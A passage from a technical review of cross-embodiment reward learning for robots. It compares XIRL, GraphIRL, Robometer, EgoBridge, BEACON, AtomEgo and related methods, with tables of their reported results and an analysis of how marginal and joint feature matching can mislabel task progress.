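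A constant encoder matches the marginals perfectly but does badly on this loss. With four frames per video, every cycle returns to the average position, 2.5, so the loss averages 1.25. The loss also excludes the folded encoder, because cycles starting from two gripper stages with the same features cannot both return to where they started.

However, the loss penalizes the encoder that counts objects in the zone. Suppose the last four frames of a ten-frame hand video all show a finished task. A counting encoder gives them identical features, so a cycle from any of them returns to their average position, frame 8.5, and their loss again averages 1.25. To lower that loss, the encoder has to represent something that changes while progress doesn't, such as the hand withdrawing.

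### What the videos have to share

Zakka and colleagues assume that every video shows a success and that any two bodies pass through some common set of states, however differently they work. The second assumption is only partly true of sweeping. Suppose the encoder maps gripper frames with zero, one, two and three objects in the zone to the features 0, 2, 4 and 6. If the hand sweeps in all three objects at once, its video contains only the features 0 and 6. The gripper's one-object frame is then closest to the hand's empty-zone frame, so the cycle returns to the gripper's first frame instead of its second, and the loss is about 0.96.

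The encoder can lower this loss by giving the hand intermediate features in the middle of its stroke, while the zone is still empty. That pairing is reasonable if progress means being partway through the job, but it makes the hand's score too high if progress means the share of objects in the zone.

### Reversed videos have the same loss

The cycle loss does not determine which end of a video is the start. Suppose the encoder reverses the order of the gripper's features, so that the first frame gets the last frame's features and the last gets the first's. A cycle that starts in the hand's video still gives the same result, because the average in step 1 runs over all the gripper's frames regardless of order.

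A cycle that starts in the gripper's video also has the same loss. If that video has L frames, the features of frame t now belong to frame L + 1 − t. A cycle starting there finds the same neighbor and returns with the same probabilities, but each probability is now assigned to the mirrored frame number, so the average return is L + 1 − μ instead of μ. Its distance from the starting frame is still |μ − t|.

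The reversed pairing therefore has the same loss as the correct one. Reversing any video separately also leaves the loss unchanged. Swapping two middle stages keeps the loss close to zero if the features of different stages are far enough apart. These results follow from the formula, but Zakka and colleagues report no case of this happening.

Several things make it unlikely in their experiments. A single network, pretrained to recognize objects in photographs, encodes each frame separately. The simulated bodies also share a scene and an overhead camera, which makes it harder for the network to treat one body's images differently from another's.

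A reversal would also shift the goal, which is the average final feature. If features equal progress on two training bodies and 1 minus progress on a third, that average is 2/3 instead of 1. The reward then peaks when two objects are in the zone on the first two bodies, and when one object is in the zone on the third, so a robot trained on it would stop early.

These safeguards weaken when the cameras differ. In the earlier example with opposed cameras, the encoder that outputs how far right the objects appear can also have a low cycle loss.

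### Sweeping with four bodies

The benchmark that accompanied XIRL has three sticks of different lengths and a round gripper with two arms. Zakka and colleagues trained a policy for each body on the true reward and kept 1,000 successful demonstrations from each:

| Body | Mean length (steps) | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| Long stick | 48.0 | 28.5 |
| Medium stick | 59.9 | 27.9 |
| Short stick | 81.7 | 35.0 |
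| Gripper | 110.8 | 39.8 |

In the transfer test, XIRL trained its encoder on three bodies and used the resulting reward to teach the fourth, with five random seeds per body. Learning was faster with this reward than with three earlier kinds. One came from a classifier that recognizes final frames, and another from features trained to be similar for neighboring frames and different for distant ones. The third came from features that pair frames at the same fraction of each video, which assumes that all bodies work at the same rate.

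Agents trained with XIRL's learned reward also learned at least as fast as those trained with the true reward, which changes only when an object enters or leaves the zone. The learned reward closely followed the true one on a failed and a successful attempt by the held-out short stick, which is evidence against a reversal.

These 2021 results show that the learned reward could guide a new body through the task. They do not show that a half-finished task received the same reward on each body, because Zakka and colleagues measured how well the policies swept. The policies also received the objects' positions directly, so only the reward depended on pictures.

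A smaller set of real videos gives limited evidence about reward partway through a task. People moved five pens into one cup and then into another, using nine kinds of hand or tool. Average times ranged from 10.8 seconds for a bare hand to 38.1 seconds for a pair of clamps. When a hand left the pens in the first cup, it earned roughly half the reward of a complete transfer. That score is sensible for half the task, but it comes from a single example, and the hand was one of the bodies used in training.

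### When the scene looks different

The cycle loss constrains only the images in the training videos. In *Graph Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Diverse Videos*, Kumar, Zamora and colleagues (2022) trained XIRL on the plain version of a sweeping task, then tested it with a held-out body and objects that varied in color, shape, size and orientation. It succeeded 35% of the time with the gripper and 56% with the long stick.

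Their successor, GraphIRL, keeps the cycle loss but changes the encoder's input. A detector draws a box around each object, and the encoder receives only the boxes' corners and the distances between their centers. A network then combines information about each object and its relations to the others. In the same test, GraphIRL succeeded 58% of the time with the gripper and 99% with the long stick. When the scene's appearance stayed the same, it did only about as well as XIRL, so the gain probably came from discarding appearance.

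Kumar and colleagues also learned rewards from human videos, used them to train a robot arm in simulation, and then ran the policies on a real arm. Each success rate below comes from 15 trials:

| Task | XIRL | Handwritten reward | GraphIRL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reach a marker | 0.26 | 0.93 | 0.86 |
| Push a cube to a goal | 0.27 | 0.47 | 0.60 |
| Put a peg in a box | 0.06 | 0.60 | 0.53 |

XIRL gave low rewards even to successful robot attempts, because their features stayed far from the goal computed from human videos. The same progress produced different features on the two bodies. GraphIRL avoided much of this problem with help from the simulator, which supplied the objects' locations during training. Computing the reward therefore never required finding the objects in an image of the robot.

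### What failed attempts break

If some demonstrations fail, the final frames no longer all show a finished task, so XIRL gets a poor goal by averaging them. Its cycle loss also encourages the encoder to pair the end of a failed video with the end of a successful one. Mattson and colleagues studied both problems on the sweeping benchmark. They added randomness to the actions of policies trained on the true reward to produce 200 training videos per body, spread evenly over the number of objects swept in. They trained rewards on three bodies and held out the medium stick.

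An experiment meant to isolate the pairing problem gave XIRL known examples of finished states from which to compute the goal. The resulting policy still could not bring a single object near the zone. XIRL's reward rose sharply toward the end of a failed attempt, as one would expect if training had paired failed endings with successful ones.

Mattson and colleagues tried three remedies, using the true reward to simulate human judgments:

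- Preferences. This is the preference method from the previous section, trained on 5,000 comparisons. A version that measures distance to a fixed goal performed almost identically.
- Triplets. For each ranking of three videos, training pulls the features of the top two together relative to the distance between the second and third.
- Quality buckets. The videos go into 18 groups of 32 by quality, and the cycle loss compares only videos in the same group. This needs about 600 ratings, far fewer than the 5,000 comparisons.

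They then measured how well each learned reward ranked 400 new videos per body. The first four columns give Kendall's tau, which is 1 for a perfect ranking and −1 for a reversed one, and the last gives the share of pairs in the right order:

| Method | Gripper | Long stick | Short stick | Medium stick (held out) | Pairs correct (medium stick) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| XIRL, successes only | 0.72 | 0.81 | 0.76 | 0.78 | 84% |
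| XIRL, mixed quality | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.57 | 0.61 | 75% |
| Goal classifier | 0.46 | 0.75 | 0.47 | 0.61 | 76% |
| Preferences | 0.79 | 0.81 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 85% |
| Triplets | 0.54 | 0.65 | 0.22 | 0.44 | 67% |
| Quality buckets | 0.58 | 0.53 | 0.60 | 0.52 | 71% |

How accurately a reward ranked the videos did not predict whether it could train the medium stick to sweep. The rewards learned from preferences and from buckets both worked well, with preferences slightly ahead, although the bucket reward ranked the videos less accurately than the mixed-quality XIRL reward, which failed. Mattson and colleagues suggest that a reward can rank most videos correctly and still be wrong in a small but critical set of states. A robot that searches for high reward may find those states.

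The scores also compare videos only within each body, so a reward could rank every body's videos well and still use a different scale for each body.

Triplets performed about as poorly as the goal classifier during policy training. Mattson and colleagues suspect that the mixed data or their choice of distance caused this. The training rule may also have contributed, because it pulls the top two videos together however different they are. For example, if one video ends with three objects in the zone, a second with one and a third with none, the rule pulls the first two together and pushes the last two apart, although the first two differ more.

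None of the remedies matched XIRL trained only on successes, whose policies swept in all three objects quickly and consistently. The preference reward jumped when an object entered the zone but gave little guidance between jumps, and it rose little once two objects were in. Policies trained on it tried to push in as many objects as possible at once. XIRL's reward kept rising even while the agent moved away from the zone to fetch more objects.

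### Elapsed time as a progress label

Most of the recent reward models built for many robots learn from progress labels, and the easiest label to obtain is elapsed time. In a successful video of T frames, frame t gets the label t/T. Liang, Korkmaz and colleagues (2026) used this label in *Robometer* to train a model on more than a million recordings covering 21 robot bodies, along with human videos.

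The label assumes that every body spends the same share of its time on each part of the task. The original sweeping data violate that assumption. If every video follows the proportions in that table, the average labels are:

| Objects in the zone | True progress | Hand label | Gripper label |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.10 | 0.20 |
| 1 | 1/3 | 0.30 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 2/3 | 0.50 | 0.70 |
| 3 | 1 | 0.80 | 0.90 |

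A label of 0.50 means two objects for the hand and one for the gripper. A model that fits these labels perfectly will score the same progress differently on the two bodies.

Exact marginal matching can cause the same distortion. If progress never falls during a video, a frame's time label t/T is also its percentile rank by progress. Matching frames by time label therefore pairs the two bodies' frames by percentile, as the encoder in the earlier example did.

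Robometer's designers inspected ten recordings from each data source to find where the task ended, because some operators had kept recording afterward. Cutting the sweeping videos at completion would reduce the gap between the hand's and gripper's labels for one object from 0.20 to about 0.13 (0.50 for the hand and 0.63 for the gripper). The remaining gap comes from the gripper's slow start. Zhang and colleagues note that real progress often jumps when a robot completes a subgoal and stays flat while it searches or aligns a part.

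Robometer adds two other kinds of training signal. The model learns which of two videos better completes a task, and it sees videos with a segment played backward, for which the labels fall. The comparisons let it learn from failed attempts that have no progress labels. Its designers tested it on 976 recordings from three institutions, covering six bodies, three of them absent from the training data:

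| Training signal | Correlation with frame number | Ranking of failed, partial and successful attempts (Kendall's tau) |
|---|---|---|
| Progress labels only | 0.93 | 0.31 |
| Plus comparisons | 0.95 | 0.54 |
| Plus failed attempts | 0.94 | 0.64 |

The correlation hardly changed while the ranking improved greatly, so the correlation is a poor measure of whether a model can recognize failure. Neither the correlation nor the ranking compares the scores of two bodies at the same stage of the task.

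Other models weaken the assumption about time. *Event2Reward* (2026) keeps time labels but adds relations between moments of the same recording, so its score can stall or fall. *Robo-Dopamine* predicts the change between two states as a fraction of the whole task. Zhang and colleagues list it among methods in which people mark key frames and software fills in the labels between them. If people mark the same events for every body, differences in pace can distort the scale only between consecutive marks.

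### Replacing time with task state

*Yuheng* measures progress against a single demonstration. Someone picks key frames from it and gives each a progress value. For a new picture, the model estimates the probability that it matches each key frame, then averages the frames' values, weighted by those probabilities. A picture judged 30% likely to match a frame at 0.25 and 70% likely to match one at 0.70 scores 0.565. When the value given to the middle key frame of a drawer task was changed from 20% to 60%, the model's score for that frame moved from 20.3% to 59.9%. An instruction such as "close the drawer" doesn't determine how much progress the middle frame represents, so two robot bodies need the same progress scale before their scores can agree.

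The *Yuheng* report also compares time labels with labels that AI models assigned by following a written rubric for each task. The test covers 90 new tasks and 1,101 recordings, and about 60% of the recordings show unsuccessful attempts. For the smaller of two models, the average error was 21.9 percentage points with time labels and 11.3 with rubric labels. For the larger model, the errors were 24.6 and 9.8 points, respectively.

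The training data differed in more than its labels. Training with time labels used pairs of frames from the same successful video, while training with rubric labels also used failures and pairs from different videos. The test labels came from the same rubric procedure, with human checks, so the test probably favored the models trained on rubric labels.

As part of a survey, Liang and colleagues ran a broader comparison of 27 evaluators on 1,117 real recordings of five bodies. They also found that moment-to-moment scores followed the time elapsed in an attempt more closely than the state of the task. Their tests check which of two situations should score higher, or whether a model should decline to judge, but they don't set a target value that every body should reach at a given stage.

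### Scores at equal progress

Cameras are easier to compare than bodies, because several can film the same attempt. Tu, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *AnyviewMeter*, did this in simulation, where the simulator's state supplies the true progress. They tested the original Robometer, a version fine-tuned on the task's images, and their own version, which also receives the camera's geometry and a second, fixed view. These are the average errors for pushing a cube, on a scale from 0 to 1:

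| Model | Directions seen in training | Edge of that range | Farther out | Changed field of view |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original Robometer, one view | 0.242 | 0.234 | 0.262 | 0.245 |
| Fine-tuned, one view | 0.074 | 0.097 | 0.163 | 0.074 |
| With geometry, two views | 0.033 | 0.040 | 0.043 | 0.034 |

The original model was about equally wrong from every direction. Fine-tuning made it much more accurate but more dependent on the camera's direction, with more than twice the error from the farthest directions. The fine-tuned model showed a similar pattern on peg insertion, but not on picking up or stacking cubes. The two-view version did best, partly because the fixed camera supplied information the other could miss.

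Scores from two camera views can be equally wrong and still differ. If a half-finished task gets 0.3 from one view and 0.7 from another, both scores are off by 0.2. Tu and colleagues therefore also define a cross-view spread, the standard deviation of the scores for the same state across different views. The spread is 0.2 in this example and would be zero if both views gave 0.3.

For bodies, the closest equivalent is a demonstration in *Yuheng*. *Yuheng* scored two robots' progress against four key frames, labelled 0%, 33%, 66% and 100%, from a video of a human hand placing a cucumber in a crate. A two-fingered gripper scored 97.6% when it finished, and a five-fingered robot hand scored 90.1%. In a failed attempt, the robot hand reached 42.3% while holding the cucumber and fell to 1.1% after dropping it outside the crate. The two successful scores differ by 7.5 points at equal progress, but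 they come from one successful attempt per robot at a single task. Both were measured at the end of the task, so they don't show whether the two robots' scores would agree halfway through.

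## What have human-to-robot experiments found about marginal and joint matching?

Most experiments that transfer skills from people to robots train policies rather than rewards, so they test whether aligned features help a robot act, and only indirectly whether the features measure progress. In a sweeping task, the gripper needs much the same next move whether one object or two are in the zone. Features that confuse those stages could still support a good policy, but a reward based on them would miss the progress from one object to two.

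The experiments also use action labels, which reward learning usually lacks. They train a policy by behavior cloning, which copies demonstrated actions, and the robot's own demonstrations supply the right actions for the target domain. If an encoder gave the gripper's finished frames the same features as the hand's empty-zone frames, a shared policy would have to withdraw the gripper but reach for an object with the hand, so the cloning loss would rise. The action labels discourage some of the wrong pairings that matching alone permits.

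### Pairing by motion

Punamiya, Patel and colleagues (2025), in *EgoBridge*, trained one policy on demonstrations by a robot and by people wearing camera glasses. The robot carried the same glasses, which removed most of the difference in cameras. Their method matches the joint distribution of features and actions. Each training step works as follows:

1. Draw a batch of human samples and an equal batch of robot samples. Each sample has an observation and the motion that followed it.
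2. For each robot sample, find the human sample with the most similar motion.
3. Compute a cost for every human–robot pair, equal to the squared distance between their features. Multiply the cost by a small number λ if step 2 selected the pair.
4. Use optimal transport to find the cheapest way to pair the batches, then adjust the encoder to lower the total cost along with the cloning loss.

Step 2 uses dynamic time warping, which compares two motions after stretching or compressing parts of them in time. If a hand's position runs 0, 10, 20, 20, 20 cm and a slower gripper's runs 0, 0, 10, 10, 20 cm, the squared differences add up to 300 when compared step by step. Time warping pairs equal positions and gives a distance of 0. This matters because people can be two or three times as fast as a remotely operated robot.

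With λ = 0.1, a selected pair with a squared feature distance of 9 is scored at 0.9, lower than an unselected pair with a squared distance of 4. The same discount applies when the encoder is updated, so training pulls the selected pair together only a tenth as strongly. The discount may therefore help mainly by keeping training from pulling wrong pairs together.

Similar motion doesn't guarantee equal progress. Pushing the first object into the zone can look just like pushing the third, so this rule could pair an empty zone with one that already holds two objects.

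The most informative test used a cabinet of 24 drawers in four quadrants. The robot had to put a toy in an open drawer and close it. The robot's 144 demonstrations covered three quadrants, while an hour of human demonstrations covered all four. Two attempts per drawer imply about 36 trials on drawers the robot had seen and 12 on drawers only people had demonstrated. The counts below follow from those totals:

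| Alignment | Success, seen drawers | Success, unseen drawers |
|---|---|---|
| Joint, pairs chosen by time warping | 47% (17 of 36) | 33% (4 of 12) |
| Marginal | 33% (12 of 36) | 17% (2 of 12) |
| None | 22% (8 of 36) | 0% (0 of 12) |
| Joint, pairs chosen step by step | 14% (5 of 36) | 17% (2 of 12) |

The paper's text gives 17% instead of 14% for the first figure in the last row, a difference of one trial.

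Marginal matching did worse than joint matching and better than no alignment, but neither difference is well established. On seen drawers, a 95% interval for the advantage of joint over marginal matching runs from about −9 to +36 percentage points. On unseen drawers, the two methods differ by two trials. Joint matching beat no alignment by 25 points on seen drawers, with an interval from about 4 to 46. These intervals don't account for variation between training runs.

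The two ways of choosing pairs gave the clearest contrast, with 17 successes for one and 5 for the other. Poor pairs removed the benefit of joint matching on seen drawers, even though the data and the kind of loss were the same.

Punamiya and colleagues also tested MimicPlay, an earlier method that matches marginal distributions with a different measure. It succeeded on 14% of seen drawers, a lower rate than the policy with no alignment. But MimicPlay also splits the policy into a planner and a controller, so its matching may not be the cause of the lower rate.

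### Allowing for unequal data

Ordinary optimal transport has to match every sample in both batches. In the original sweeping data, the hand has 20 extra finished frames and the gripper has 20 extra empty-zone frames, so at least 20 of the 100 pairs must be wrong, even if the matching favors pairs with similar motion.

Unbalanced transport lets samples go unmatched, with a penalty. If the cost of pairing a finished frame with an empty-zone frame exceeds the penalty, the optimal plan leaves both unmatched. Cheng, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *Generalizable Domain Adaptation for Sim-and-Real Policy Co-Training*, used unbalanced transport to combine many simulated demonstrations with a few from the target domain. Their pairing cost uses the arm's pose because the same action can have different effects under a simulated and a real controller. They also fill each batch from recordings with similar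 movements so that good pairs are available.

Zhang, Qi and Yang (2026), in *BEACON*, later tested unbalanced transport against their own method. Both studies also tested maximum mean discrepancy, the kernel-based form of marginal matching, and a policy trained on both domains with no alignment loss. Neither study used human data. The table shows average scores, where 1 is perfect, and "new positions" means starting positions missing from the target demonstrations:

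| Study and test | No alignment | Mean discrepancy | Unbalanced transport |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheng and colleagues, images | 0.71 | 0.50 | 0.78 |
| Same, new positions | 0.28 | 0.27 | 0.37 |
| Cheng and colleagues, 3D points | 0.62 | 0.46 | 0.68 |
| Same, new positions | 0.47 | 0.40 | 0.59 |
| BEACON, simulation, new textures | 0.32 | 0.60 | 0.52 |
| BEACON, simulation, new textures and camera | 0.18 | 0.41 | 0.32 |
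| BEACON, real robot | 0.49 | 0.61 | 0.62 |
| Same, new positions | 0.24 | 0.22 | 0.36 |

(The second row averages the six task scores. The paper prints 0.30 for mean discrepancy, which doesn't match them.)

Marginal matching lowered the score by 21 points in the first row and raised it by 28 in the fifth. The two studies used the same simulation software, arm model and policy type, and both included a block-stacking task with changed textures. On that task, unbalanced transport scored 0.66 in one study and 0.68 in the other, while mean discrepancy scored 0.44 and 0.87, and no alignment scored 0.54 and 0.33. The tasks were not identical, but differences this large suggest that the comparison depends heavily on how each team set up its baselines. In BEACON's simulations where only textures changed, adjusting just the weight on source demonstrations raised the average score without alignment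 from 0.32 to 0.45.

BEACON's own method gives each short window of source data a learned weight, which falls as the window's features get farther from those of the target data. It has no loss that pulls features together. It had the best average in all four BEACON tests, at 0.64, 0.45, 0.79 and 0.56. When transferring stacking to a real robot, it tended to give high weights to the slow placement near the end of a demonstration and low weights to the faster movement before it. The weights therefore vary with the stage of the task, although the method does not estimate how common each stage is in the target data.

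On the real robot, the policy aligned by mean discrepancy lost its advantage at new positions. By the stricter of two standards for stacking, its successes fell from 8 of 20 attempts to 1, while those of the policy without alignment fell from 5 to 3. The two-attempt difference at new positions is weak evidence that matching did harm there.

### Mean discrepancy against a domain discriminator

The way a method measures the gap between distributions can matter as much as the choice to match them. Watahiki, Iwase and colleagues (2024), in *Cross-Domain Policy Transfer by Representation Alignment via Multi-Domain Behavioral Cloning*, compared mean discrepancy with a domain discriminator, the adversary of earlier sections. They trained an encoder and a shared policy on simple tasks demonstrated in both domains. Then they froze the encoder, taught the policy a new task in the source domain, and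 tested it in the target domain. These are average success rates over nine runs:

| Transfer | Cloning only | With mean discrepancy | With discriminator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same maze agent, with coordinates swapped and actions inverted | 0.48 | 0.93 | 0.81 |
| Point to legged "ant" in a maze | 0.52 | 0.54 | 0.45 |
| Lifting a block with a different arm and gripper | 0.64 | 0.63 | 0.11 |
| Reaching, different camera | 0.50 | 0.64 | 0.46 |
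| Opening a window, different camera | 0.02 | 0.64 | 0.10 |

In a sixth test, with a smaller change to the maze agent, all three scored above 0.9.

The discriminator did worse than mean discrepancy every time, and on the block-lifting task it did far worse than cloning alone. Watahiki and colleagues think a discriminator requires a complete match even when the two domains visit states with different frequencies. Mean discrepancy with a Gaussian kernel also reaches its minimum only at a complete match, so the practical difference is probably how strongly each loss aligns the distributions before training ends.

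Extra information about correspondence partly reversed the drop in scores. When training used the discriminator, adding the temporal cycle loss from the previous section raised the score on block lifting from 0.11 to 0.39 and on opening a window from 0.10 to 0.43. When training used mean discrepancy, adding the same loss lowered the window score from 0.64 to 0.33, so its effect depends on what else is in the training objective.

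### When joint matching did not help

In *AtomEgo*, Wu, Zheng and colleagues (2026) tried motion-guided transport on a much larger scale, pretraining policies on about 2,659 hours of human and robot data. They applied the alignment loss only to the roughly 20 hours that came from people and robots doing the same set of tasks. Time warping of hand and gripper paths guided the transport, so this was a form of joint matching.

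After pretraining, each policy had further training on robot demonstrations of seven tasks. Wu and colleagues then ran ten trials per task under normal conditions and ten with one change, such as dimmer light or a heavier cup:

| Pretraining | Normal conditions | Changed conditions | All trials |
|---|---|---|---|
| With transport | 27 of 70 | 22 of 70 | 49 of 140 |
| Without transport | 31 of 70 | 30 of 70 | 61 of 140 |

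Transport did not improve control, and it fell furthest behind under changed conditions. Over all trials, a 95% interval for its effect runs from about 20 points worse to 3 points better, which is stronger evidence against a large benefit than it is evidence of harm. Even this interval assumes that the trials are independent, but success varied greatly by task, so one or two tasks could account for the whole gap. For instance, a baseline pretrained only on robot data succeeded in all ten normal trials at cooking bread and in none at placing a plate.

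Another version used the matched human data more successfully. It learned first from human video, then from the 20 hours of matched data with hand and gripper motions expressed in the same terms, and finally from robot data. It succeeded in 45 of 70 normal trials and 30 of 70 changed ones, compared with 30 and 16 for the robot-only baseline. This version differs from the transport version in several ways, so the result does not show how much aligning the motions helped.

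### Pairs recorded on purpose

*UniLatent* (2026) uses paired renderings of the two bodies instead of inferring pairs from a mixed batch. It freezes the target robot's encoder and trains the source encoder to produce the same features for the paired image.

*UMI-Bridge* (2026) links bare hands to a robot through a handheld gripper. The same operator did each task twice in a row in the same scene, first bare-handed and then with the gripper, which gave 2,027 reliable pairs of clips. The gripper also recorded its own motion, and the features were trained to predict that motion. Across three robot tasks, the resulting policy succeeded in 55 of 60 trials, compared with 44 for a policy trained on the same handheld and robot data without alignment.

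A variant that learned only to predict how the picture would change succeeded in 32 trials, fewer than with no alignment, although it predicted those changes better than the full method. Features can therefore describe a video well and still miss the motion a robot needs. The policy tests don't show how much the pairs contributed, because the full method also used action labels and linked the head and wrist cameras. The robot also used the same gripper design as the handheld device, so the change of body was much smaller than from a hand to a gripper.

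*HARP-VLA* (Zhu, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) uses paired human and robot videos. One part of the loss moves a robot video's features toward those of the paired human video. Another keeps the paired video closer than other videos are on average, which rules out an encoder that gives every video the same features. Real-world success was 7.1 points higher than with the best alternative tested.

Both parts of that loss compare a single summary of each video. If the summary is an average over frames, reversing the order of the features doesn't change it, so these terms cannot identify the frame where the task is half finished. A separate prediction task links frames. After time warping aligns the two videos, the model summarizes a movement in one and uses that summary to predict the next features in the other.

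### What explains the differences?

Pair quality is the explanation with the most direct support, because EgoBridge compared two pairing rules while changing little else. It may also help explain AtomEgo's result. Punamiya and colleagues warn that time warping may be less informative when one policy learns many tasks. AtomEgo's matched recordings include putting a mug in a bowl and putting a bottle in a basket. The hand follows a similar path in both, so a rule based on paths could pair recordings of different tasks.

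Label shift is a plausible cause, but none of these comparisons varies how often each stage of a task occurs while holding the rest fixed. EgoBridge's drawer data has a similar imbalance in location. If each source's demonstrations are spread evenly over the quadrants it covers, a quarter of the human data has no robot data from the same quadrant. Exact marginal matching would have to give those human frames features that belong to other quadrants. EgoBridge's joint version also uses ordinary transport, so it faces the same problem, yet it had the best results on the unseen drawers. It trains with a cloning loss as well as an alignment loss, and the cloning loss can keep the features from matching completely.

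The amount of target data differed too, from 10 demonstrations per task in Cheng and colleagues' simulations to 144 for EgoBridge's drawers and hundreds of hours of robot data in AtomEgo. Alignment has less to add when the robot can already learn the task from its own data. AtomEgo's final round of training used only robot data, which could have undone some of the alignment. AtomEgo also sent human and robot features to separate output layers, so even if two features matched exactly, what the human layer had learned about that feature would not pass to the robot layer. EgoBridge used one output network for both.

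The studies tested different kinds of generalization. In EgoBridge, the human data included the quadrant missing from the target data, and in the two simulation studies, the source data covered the new positions. Good alignment could therefore transfer knowledge that the target data lacked. AtomEgo changed the lighting, an object's weight or its position without arranging for the matched human recordings to cover those changes.

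Each team also had a stake in the outcome because it was testing its own method. EgoBridge, Cheng and colleagues' method and BEACON each had the best average in their own paper, and BEACON's designers ran the comparison in which it beat unbalanced transport. By contrast, Wu and colleagues reported that the transport they added in AtomEgo did not help, and they left it out of their default method.

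### Why overlapping feature plots do not settle it

Several of these papers support their methods with plots in which human and robot features, or simulated and real ones, form a single cloud. The plots use t-SNE and UMAP, which map feature vectors to two dimensions and are designed to keep close neighbors close. An overlapping cloud suggests that the two domains have similar features, but it does not show which frames are neighbors. Even the encoder that reverses the gripper's progress would produce a perfect overlap.

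BEACON gives measurements as well as plots. These are for block stacking with changed textures, where a linear classifier tried to tell the two domains apart from the features:

| Training | Feature distance | Classifier error (chance is 50%) | Success |
|---|---|---|---|
| No alignment | 0.534 | 0% | 0.33 |
| Mean discrepancy | 0.082 | 58% | 0.87 |
| Unbalanced transport | 0.124 | 0% | 0.68 |
| BEACON | 0.168 | 13% | 0.89 |

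Unbalanced transport reduced the distance between the two domains' features to less than a quarter of what it was without alignment. The classifier still identified the domain without error, so the features were closer but still separable.

Zhang and colleagues conclude that closer alignment does not necessarily improve transfer. Comparing mean discrepancy with BEACON supports this only weakly, because their success rates of 0.87 and 0.89 differ by two trials in 100. Comparing unbalanced transport with BEACON supports it more strongly, because unbalanced transport brought the features closer but succeeded 21 percentage points less often. In AtomEgo, too, the version with separate output layers gave human and robot videos of the same task the most similar features, but it controlled the robot less well than the version trained in stages. It also separated different tasks least well.

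However, Punamiya and colleagues found that methods with more overlap tended to succeed more often. In *A Mechanistic Analysis of Sim-and-Real Co-Training in Generative Robot Policies*, Lei, Liu and colleagues (2026) report a strong positive correlation between alignment and success for policies trained on both simulated and real data. They add that good features also keep the two domains distinguishable, so that the policy can adapt its actions to each.

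A correlation like this doesn't show that alignment caused the success. Learning the task well can also bring features together, since the policy then has to get the same information from both domains. BEACON reduced the feature distance from 0.534 to 0.168 without a training loss for reducing it, and Watahiki and colleagues found that behavioral cloning alone aligned features in several of their tests.

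Checking which human and robot frames are closest in feature space is more useful than checking whether the two feature distributions overlap. Punamiya and colleagues found that the closest frames under their method were in the same phase of the task, while those under MimicPlay often had little in common. They showed examples but didn't count how often the phases agreed. Even that count would be too coarse for a progress reward, because one phase, such as carrying an object, can cover a wide range of progress.
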